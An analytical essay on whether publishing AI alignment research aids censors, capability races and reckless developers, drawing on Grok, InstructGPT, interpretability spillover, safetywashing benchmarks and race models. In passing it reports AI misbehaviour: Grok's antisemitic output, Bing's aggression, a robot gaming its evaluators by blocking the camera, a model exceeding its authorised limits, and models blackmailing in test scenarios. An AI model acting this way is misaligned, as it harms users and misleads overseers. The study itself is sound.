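Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private actor is Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Citing 2025 press reports, they write that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary gender, and that Grok's tone soon changed. Grok also promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann regard this as deliberate realignment with Musk's politics and say the shifts apparently came from changes to the system prompt.

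After updates that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok produced antisemitic answers, praised Hitler and denied the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Nobody seems to have wanted these effects. They resemble emergent misalignment, except that new instructions were apparently enough to cause them, without further training.

The Grok case is poor evidence that published research helps manipulators, since nobody needs a research paper to edit a system prompt. A better argument for caution is that the changes drew attention at once because they had unwanted results. A more precise technique might have shifted Grok's opinions on only a few chosen subjects, and far fewer people would have noticed.

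### Whether publication made these uses possible

None of these cases shows that a developer could censor or manipulate only because someone had published a safety technique. Good evidence might be that a company tried and failed to control its model, then succeeded after a particular paper came out, or that engineers said a paper had solved their problem. Ball and Hackemann offer no such evidence. They show only that censors use the same methods as safety researchers.

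Governments were censoring search engines and social media long before chatbots existed, so keyword filters don't support the argument that publishing safety techniques helps developers with harmful aims. The Chinese standard is somewhat better evidence, because it recommends reinforcement learning, further training on safety labels, and machine unlearning, which means making a model forget something. Researchers have discussed all of these openly for years, and their papers probably saved Chinese engineers at least some work. But Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University helped to draft the standard, and organisations like these may have been able to develop the methods independently. They also had a commercial reason to learn preference training, since customers want a chatbot that does what they ask.

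Ball and Hackemann record the objection that governments can censor in other ways. China blocks Western chatbots, as Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) notes, and its authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in one three-month period. A government without good alignment methods could still use these cruder ones, but they are not a full substitute, because blocking a foreign chatbot cannot make a domestic one argue the government's case to everyone who asks.

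The law also restrains some actors. In liberal democracies, courts and constitutions limit what governments can suppress, but courts are least able to stop the governments that most want to censor. The European Union also has rules against manipulative uses of AI. Ball and Hackemann reply that such rules work only where the rule of law is strong and the state can check whether companies comply. In the United States, constitutional free speech protections might shield a company that slants its own model.

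Despite these cases, Ball and Hackemann think ending alignment research would do more harm than good. They mention reported suicides after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, the help that criminals and terrorists could get from models without safeguards, and the greater harm that misaligned systems could do as they begin to act with less supervision. They ask instead for independent tests, competition between many models, public education, and papers that discuss possible misuse seriously. Their reasons for continuing the research do not settle whether to publish it, since a company could use a new method to improve its own chatbot without telling anyone how the method works.

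## When safety research also makes AI more capable

A company that uses a safety technique to improve its chatbot can sell more subscriptions and spend the money on building a stronger model. This kind of capability spillover is another way the second premise of the barrier argument could be true, because a dangerous actor who never applies the technique could still buy, copy or steal the stronger model.

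Most of the dispute concerns preference training and interpretability. Companies have already used preference training in commercial products, while the argument over interpretability is mainly about what would happen if it worked much better than it does now.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It was good at continuing a piece of text but often ignored instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make it follow instructions more reliably. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's answers, and they called the resulting models InstructGPT.

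Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that improving the alignment of existing models was a better investment at the time than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers cared about.

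These results don't show that InstructGPT had more knowledge than GPT-3. Its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in. GPT-3 could already answer questions about computer code if the user worded the request carefully, and InstructGPT made that careful wording unnecessary.

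A model that is easier to use may be as useful to someone with a harmful aim as one that knows more. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that making models better at following instructions also makes them "easier to misuse". When they told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

### How much ChatGPT owed to preference training

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained this way, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. That month Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on preference training at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

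He argued that researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could study the harder problems of alignment. He thought the method added little to OpenAI's income at the time, because training a model to imitate good human answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed it as it became more valuable. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it unhelpful, since people would underestimate what the systems could do and then have to adjust more abruptly. His "wild" guess was that all his work on preference training and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

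Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought preference training was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT only Anthropic, founded largely by people from OpenAI, had set up something similar.

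Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to try. He thought an earlier OpenAI model trained on human-written examples was only modestly worse than its successor trained on preferences. He and Habryka ended up closer to agreement than they had begun. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

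A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards its users. Habryka took this as evidence for his view, since he believed Microsoft had built the chatbot without preference training. But he was relying on another forum member's guess, and a critic replied that the chatbot might just have had poor training data. Another commenter suggested that preference training prevents bad answers more than it improves good ones. If so, preference training is more useful to a company that worries about its reputation than to a criminal, who can ignore an offensive answer and ask again.

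Much of ChatGPT's effect on investment did not depend on publication, because investors would have seen how popular it was even if OpenAI had kept the training method secret. Publication mattered more to other companies that wanted to build a chatbot, because it saved them some of the work of finding out how.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

The usual example of spillover from interpretability research begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to draw on earlier text. The paper describes pairs of heads that work together to continue a pattern. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", these induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. The paper argues that they play a major part in a model's ability to learn from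 whatever text the user gives it.

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) proposed H3, an architecture that uses a state space model instead of attention. A state space model carries forward a running summary of the text, so the work grows only slightly faster than the length.

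The forum essay *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces how the earlier research helped. The H3 researchers wanted their model to be good at associative recall, which means seeing a list of pairs and then producing one half of a pair when given the other. They sketched how a small attention model could do this and credited the induction heads paper for the idea. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) built on H3, and the essay quotes a passage in which the Hyena researchers credit earlier work on the inner workings of transformers.

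The essay predicted that neither architecture would become the state of the art or bring powerful AI much closer. One commenter knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an improvement, but none whose improvement had lasted as models grew. The essay's prediction now looks too strong for H3. The Mamba architecture, from December 2023, simplified H3's basic building block, and in 2025 IBM and Nvidia both released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

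Even so, it is hard to say how much of this depended on interpretability. State space models came from a separate line of research already under way, and H3 is named after HiPPO, one of the techniques from that research. The study of induction heads gave H3's researchers a useful clue about what their models lacked, but they might have found this by testing the models on recall.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

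Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very powerful AI, has long supported interpretability research, but he thinks some of it should eventually become private. He guesses that the field is not yet close to findings that would greatly improve AI systems, and he accepts that secrecy now would slow the field's growth. But if researchers come to understand models well enough to prevent a catastrophe, he expects them to discover major capability improvements along the way. He would like them to share such findings freely within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use them to build more powerful AI. He also says that people who want more secrecy should worry about ordinary capability research long before interpretability.

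Concern about H3 was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote an essay on the same question. They proposed deciding case by case whether to publish a finding, comparing how far it advances alignment with how far it could advance capability. Under their proposal, researchers could clearly publish a way to detect that one particular model is lying. They might not publish an explanation of why some architectures learn faster than others, and would first show it to a few trusted people.

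The test is hard to apply because a finding's usefulness for safety and its usefulness for capability tend to grow together. Hobbhahn and Chan expect better tools to be more useful for both. They also think a handful of decisions will account for most of the harm or benefit, so a researcher who has published five minor results without incident has learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

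Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks what researchers choose to work on matters more than whether they publish it. He thinks that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wants a large field with many academics, and he worries that secrecy would prevent that.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the fact that far more researchers work on capability than on alignment. Some say that interpretability papers add very little to capability research but a lot to safety research. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that the larger group will make more use of any new finding. Another replied that this does not follow, because one more way to improve a model hardly helps if there are already many easy ones, while a single workable way to align it could be extremely valuable if there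 are almost no others.

In reply to warnings like these, a sceptic asked for one major advance in AI that had depended decisively on understanding a model's internals. The best suggestion was Hyena, which was only promising at that point. The lack of clear examples may be reassuring, or it may just mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to help anyone. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher in the field, thinks alignment will require understanding a language model well enough that a person could write by hand a program as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. He would expect that much understanding to make AI much more capable too.

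More recent work gives the optimists some support. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a feature associated with villains and used it to make misaligned models behave better. Weakening this feature does not teach a model any new skill. But this is only one kind of result, and it falls far short of the understanding Bushnaq has in mind.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

These arguments rely heavily on intuition. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) instead measured whether more capable models also do better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safety that researchers use.

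They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models:

capability score = (weight 1 × result on test 1) + … + (weight 12 × result on test 12)

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Higher safety scores always meant safer models. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and near zero means little relationship. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 67.5%.

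| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reading long passages, as used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
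| Not just repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested correlated closely with general capability. They warn that developers can therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing. They also found that researchers often test methods for supervising advanced AI on difficult science questions, so a method that improves the scores may simply make the model better at science. Because the safety field tends to publish openly, it may also be publishing work that mainly improves capability.

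The correlations show that more capable models tend to score higher on certain safety tests, but they do not show whether applying a safety technique makes a model more capable. To find that out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the technique and compare the two versions' abilities, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they found that some of InstructGPT's test scores had fallen. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, the research on making models' workings transparent, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

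How strongly safety correlates with capability can depend heavily on how safety is measured. Ren and colleagues examined two ways of scoring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that one had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy and the other 20.1%. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a similar contrast among eight AI agents that operate phones, whose general capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one measure of safety and 0.239 with another.

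*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a related study of up to 22 newer models, using different benchmarks. In one, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A measure that counted correct judgements of both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. That second figure had been 0.85 with the first nine models, so results from a small group of models can be very misleading. Models with more knowledge also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

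### Who gains from the spillover

Even when safety research increases capability, the gain may not help a dangerous actor catch up with its rivals. Suppose a hostile government's AI developer is two years behind the leading company, and a new paper saves everyone six months. The developer is still two years behind. It will reach each level of capability six months sooner, but so will the people building defences. Some defences, such as new laws or repairs to a power grid, will take as long as before.

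If the leading company was already using the method, however, publishing it speeds up only the others, and the hostile developer is now 18 months behind. Preference training was closer to this case. OpenAI already had customers using such models when it published the InstructGPT paper, so its competitors learned more from the paper than OpenAI did. The method's low cost also favoured groups that had a model but could not afford to train a larger one. Their advantage would last only until the owners of larger models used the method too.

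A new architecture such as H3 mainly helps organisations that can train a large model from scratch. These could include a hostile government, but a terrorist group would have to wait for someone to release or sell a model built that way. Extra investment also tends to go to companies that are already strong, which may increase their lead and give thieves something more valuable to steal.

How much the gap matters depends on what the actor wants. A government that hopes to dominate its rivals has to catch up with or overtake them. A group that wants to release a pathogen only needs a system good enough to help, so it can benefit even from a gain that everyone shares equally.

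## Whether fear of accidents holds reckless developers back

If a published safety technique makes a reckless developer less afraid of an accident, the developer may deploy a system it would otherwise have left switched off, or build a more dangerous one. This is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum essay, the evidence for the effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

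The first premise of the barrier argument is true of reckless developers only if fear of an accident is stopping some of them now. The fourth premise is true only if the accidents those developers go on to cause outweigh the accidents the technique prevents elsewhere.

### A rule for when to deploy

Suppose a developer gains B if its system works and loses L if the system causes a disaster, which has probability p. Its average gain from deploying is (1 − p)B − pL, and keeping the system switched off earns it nothing. Deploying therefore pays when

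p < B ÷ (B + L)

The right-hand side is the highest risk the developer will accept. L includes only the developer's own losses, and a company can lose no more than it owns, so the developer may accept risks that the public would not.

Two hypothetical developers each have a system with a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The cautious one gains B = 1 from a safe deployment and loses L = 4 in a disaster, so it accepts risks of up to 20% and does not deploy. The bold one has B = 4 and L = 1, so it accepts risks of up to 80% and deploys. If someone publishes a method that cuts the risk to 15%, the cautious developer deploys too, and the risk from its system rises from zero to 15%. The bold developer would have deployed anyway, and the risk from its system falls from 30% to 15%. Publication therefore leaves the expected number of disasters unchanged if there are as many cautious developers as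 bold ones.

If the method cuts the risk to 3% instead, the cautious developer adds only 3 percentage points of risk, while the bold one's risk falls by 27. Nine cautious developers would then cancel out the benefit from one bold developer. In general, once the cautious developers deploy, the number needed to cancel out the benefit from each bold one is the old risk divided by the new risk, minus one.

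| Risk with the method | Risk each cautious developer adds | Fall in each bold developer's risk | Cautious developers per bold one at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None, since it still does not deploy | 5 points | Publication helps at any ratio |
| 19% | 19 points | 11 points | 0.6 |
| 15% | 15 points | 15 points | 1 |
| 10% | 10 points | 20 points | 2 |
| 3% | 3 points | 27 points | 9 |

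A slight improvement in safety does no harm because it changes nobody's decision. The worst result comes from a method that lowers the risk of an accident to just below the most that the cautious developer will accept. An excellent method is good for almost any mixture of developers.

This arithmetic assumes that every disaster is equally bad and that the public gains nothing from a system that works. It also assumes that each developer makes one decision, cares only about the average result, ignores what the other developer does, and deploys the same system as before instead of using the new method to build a stronger one. Finally, it assumes that nobody would have found the method without the publication.

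It also assumes that developers know the true risk, but they act on the risk they believe in. Guest and colleagues worry that alignment work could create a false sense of security. They mention a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. Suppose a method seems to cut the risk from 30% to 10% but really cuts it only to 25%. The cautious developer deploys a system with a 25% risk, while the bold one's risk falls by just 5 points. Publication then does more harm than good if there is more than one cautious developer for every five bold ones. A test that exposes a hidden fault has the opposite effect, because it raises the developer's estimate of the risk and may persuade the developer to stop.

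### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" that a system passes through as it gradually becomes safer. At first, an accident is so likely that even a selfish developer keeps the system switched off. In the valley, deploying it is worthwhile for the developer but not for society. Eventually, the system is safe enough that deploying it is worthwhile for society too.

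The cautious developer can fall into this valley. Suppose a disaster would do 4 units of harm to the developer and 15 to other people, while a working system would bring 1 unit of benefit to the developer and none to anyone else. Society should then accept a risk of at most 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%, but the developer accepts up to 20%. A method that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% moves the system into the valley, where the developer accepts a risk that society should not. A method that cuts it to 3% makes the risk acceptable to both.

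The same problem can arise during training, when a very capable system might already be dangerous. Regulators can also run into it if they relax too early.

Most of the remedies Guest and colleagues suggest would leave the safety technique public and change the decision to deploy. A government could require a licence for risky systems, or limit who can use very large amounts of computing power. Developers could guard their models' weights so that a more reckless group cannot steal and deploy them. Companies could also promise to give away profits above a very high level, which would reduce B. If this left the cautious developer with a fifth of its gain, the highest risk it would accept would fall from 20% to just under 5%, and the valley would close.

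Guest and colleagues put the valley third in a rough ranking of four ways that alignment work might backfire, behind faster capability progress and a false sense of security. They expect alignment work to be very beneficial if institutions deal with these problems.

### Spending safety on capability

A developer can also respond to a safety technique by building something stronger. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single AI lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Call the capability C, measured by how much the lab values it, and let S be the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have done. The lab also regards life without AI as better than a catastrophe by an amount k. A simple version of the model is

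chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

lab's average gain = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

As C increases, the value of success rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, the lab deploys nothing.

Suppose k is 1. When S is also 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. When S is 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. When S is 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance drops to 47%. As S rises further, the chance approaches 37%. Each improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely because the lab increases capability by a larger proportion than safety improved.

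This happens only because the lab can always gain more from a stronger system. If it gains nothing from a capability above 3, raising S from 4 to 8 lifts the chance of survival from 47% to 69%, and raising S to 30 lifts it to 90%. Safety work does harm at first and then helps. The essay compares this with flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary passengers, further improvements made each flight much safer, because an airline has little to gain by flying recklessly.

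An AI company that could win many customers with a slightly better model is in this respect more like a racing driver than an airline. The essay suggests that preference training may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. It leaves open whether risk compensation in AI is large or small.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets people explore the same problem with several companies. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, introduces it with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. In the model, there is a limit to the performance a company can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises that limit, so a company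 can have the same performance with more safety, or more performance with the same safety. Competition pushes each company towards more performance, which can cancel the entire safety gain. Similarly, a government with better locks on its nuclear weapons might keep more of them ready to fire.

The gain lasts if the companies are at a "performance boundary", where more performance would cost too much. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary, so a small safety improvement helps most when developers are careless. This agrees with the earlier example, in which the bold developer's risk fell and the cautious developer's rose. In the model, a benefit is certain for somewhat careful companies only if the improvement is large.

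Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that a safety improvement would increase total risk in practice, because their model produces this result only under restrictive assumptions. This counts against the fourth premise. Even if risk compensation removes 80% of a safety technique's benefit, publishing it still does some good.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft by some of the same researchers, reaches a less reassuring result. It models two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Their knowledge grows by chance, and each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy a stronger one that it does not. Safety improvements sometimes raise the total risk until the technology reaches a certain level of safety, after which further improvements always reduce it. Bitter enemies reach this level sooner because it takes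 less to tempt them into deploying the stronger version. A published technique may therefore be more likely to reduce risk between hostile states than between friendly ones, although hostility never makes the race safer.

The type of technique matters too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use this formula:

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

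The parameter A measures how productive safety work is, and α measures how quickly extra computing power improves safety. The "safety tax", θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A safety technique might raise A or lower θ. If θ is zero or negative, a developer loses no safety by improving performance. This could happen with self-driving cars, because few people would buy a fast one that often crashed.

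### When a rival may deploy first

Fear of a disaster deters a developer only if holding back would avoid the disaster. Suppose the cautious developer expects a rival to deploy a system with the same 30% risk and take the whole prize. Deploying first is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5. Standing aside is worth −0.3 × 4, or −1.2, because a disaster caused by the rival would hurt the developer just as much. The developer therefore deploys first, although it would not deploy the system if it had no rival.

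Firms usually have a reason to delay an investment that might fail badly. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in the race to AGI, the risk of catastrophe doesn't affect when each firm chooses to move, because a catastrophe would hit every competitor.

A fierce race weakens the first premise of the barrier argument, because fear of accidents no longer holds any developer back. Publishing a safety technique therefore cannot remove that restraint. In this example, it would halve the risk from 30% to 15%, provided the developers did not use the improvement to move faster.

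*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race that some team is bound to finish. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, and a disaster at 0.

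Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level s, its rival can draw level by choosing s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth s − 0.2 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.2 ÷ e before its rival prefers to win by being less safe. This limit is 0.4 with enmity of 0.5, and 0.2 with enmity of 1. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More information about other teams also increases it.

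By the same arithmetic, if a published safety technique halved how much each precaution slows a team, a lead of 0.2 would allow safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4. But when the race is closest, between teams of equal skill, no team has a lead to give up, so all of them would still choose no safety at all. The model cannot show whether fear deters anyone, since no team in it can call off the race for everybody.

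*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives goes up. The average value of achieving AGI to a firm is positive below a critical number of firms and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

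Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but whether it makes AGI safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources may let each spend more on safety as well as speed. A published technique might act partly like extra resources, because firms would no longer have to develop it themselves. If so, publication would be more useful in an industry with three leading companies than in one with twenty. The comparison is rough, since a technique that makes safety cheaper also changes how firms prefer to divide their money between safety and speed.

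*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race between three labs. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they go at full speed. The chance would fall to 53.6% if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, and to 4.1% if a common rule held them all to the same slower pace. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Safety research reduces the danger in this model, but a slower pace gives it much more time to work.

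Gan also finds that openness about *capability* could slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would choose the slower pace. In practice, labs publish late, keep some findings private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

A race can also make safety techniques less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research tries to measure risk. Measuring it helps a developer that would stop if the risk turned out to be high, but one that has decided to race may carry on regardless.

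### Testing the race on volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers recruited online, and each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

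Unsafe development also brought a larger immediate reward. Against a safe opponent, a player earned 2.4 units for unsafe development and 1 for safe development. Against an unsafe opponent, the amounts were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The winner received a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

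The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

This is some evidence against risk compensation. If people choose unsafe development equally often in both groups, the group with the lower maximum has a third less risk of a setback, so it gets the full benefit of the safer conditions.

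The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later, and the paper is inconsistent about how its choices differed from those of the other groups. A figure caption reports more unsafe choices in the two higher-risk groups, but the regression estimates point the other way and are not statistically significant. The comparison therefore cannot show whether people took more risks when the danger was very low. Even if they did, someone who chose unsafe development in every round would have had only a 10% chance of a setback, compared with 20% for someone in the 60% group who chose it in a third of the rounds.

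The clearest pattern was imitation. In the main analysis of 338 people in 172 pairs, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it, allowing for the player's own last choice and position. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind makes people less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played safely, each extra step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant and was not significant in a version that left out players' first choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

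The findings about imitation and position came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Unlike in AI development, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A company whose accidents mainly harm other people has less reason to be careful than these volunteers had.

### Two companies in 2026

OpenAI's conduct suggests that developers do sometimes hold back. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

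A method for keeping models within those limits might have allowed OpenAI to release this one on time, as the barrier argument predicts. But OpenAI learned of the fault from a safety test. If researchers had kept all their testing methods secret, other developers would be more likely to release a model like this without noticing the fault. OpenAI's decision also did not stop it from using the model internally, where an accident could still happen.

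Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This resembles the race models, in which a developer loses some of its lead by taking precautions and gains little by holding back while a rival takes the same risk. It also means fear of an accident may restrain a company one year and not the next, depending on how close its competitors are. However, a pledge is weaker evidence than a decision about a finished model, because Anthropic could still pause without having promised to, and it might have broken the old promise under pressure.

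Six companies, including both of these, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, made a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and officials understand some safety problems well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until those problems seem solved. Other problems are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may deploy a system without noticing them. Solving a well-understood problem can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to work on the others.

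Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had disputed a similar assumption in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He argued that any technical advance in safety or alignment could fail to help humanity, depending on who applies it and how. If a company is waiting for a solution before it deploys a system, whoever finds the solution in effect decides when the company deploys.

The threshold rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a system has a visible fault with a 25% chance of causing a disaster and a hidden fault with a 20% chance. The cautious developer sees a risk of 25% and waits. If someone then publishes a complete cure for the visible fault, the developer sees no risk and deploys a system that still has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The bold developer would have deployed anyway, so the cure reduces its total risk from 40% to 20% if the two faults are independent.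 Dai's argument is therefore strongest when developers are waiting for safety research and much weaker when they are racing.

Guest and colleagues give an example that supports Dai. Microsoft apparently could have improved its aggressive Bing chatbot with preference training, but did not. They suggest that this failure may have been good for the world, because the chatbot's behaviour made many people aware of the problem without doing much harm. Preference training might have hidden the problem, even though it would not necessarily have worked on more powerful systems. But the chatbot was weak, and leaving obvious faults in a system that can do serious damage would be a much more harmful way to raise awareness.

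Obvious problems may also be impossible to leave unsolved for long. A company that cannot sell its model until it fixes a fault will pay its own researchers to fix it, so other researchers who keep their solutions secret may delay deployment only briefly. Some hidden problems may appear only after researchers have solved the obvious ones. Christiano argued similarly that researchers needed a basic alignment method before they could study harder questions.

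Guest and colleagues want researchers to state whether a technique will still work on more capable systems, and outside auditors to check developers' claims. Dai's own advice is to work on the hidden problems, including by making them easier for leaders to understand, which requires researchers to tell people what they find.

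## Whether know-how is what dangerous actors lack

The third premise of the barrier argument is that dangerous actors would not soon get a safety technique if nobody published it. The premise fails if they could work out the technique themselves, and it matters little if they are held back by a shortage of something else, such as computer chips.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

In *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed weighing how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology against how much it helps people who want to prevent the misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so a paper could be slightly bad for security and still be worth publishing.

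Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. Researchers often argue that another team will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because a whole field could use it to justify publishing everything. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should decide.

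Attackers must also be able to understand a paper and apply what it describes, which may require expensive equipment or other skills. Sometimes they can use defensive knowledge for their own purposes, such as using a description of a detector to avoid detection.

Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. If only a few top scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes almost everyone else who can apply it. Releasing a ready-made program extends the zone to people with very little skill. A new idea can help even a strong team that would not have thought of it, while code mostly helps weaker teams, because a strong team could write its own from the paper. A trained model's weights help people who cannot afford to train one.

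Defenders may also already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A paper that alerts them to a danger is useful only if they had not noticed it. The benefit then depends on how many people work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

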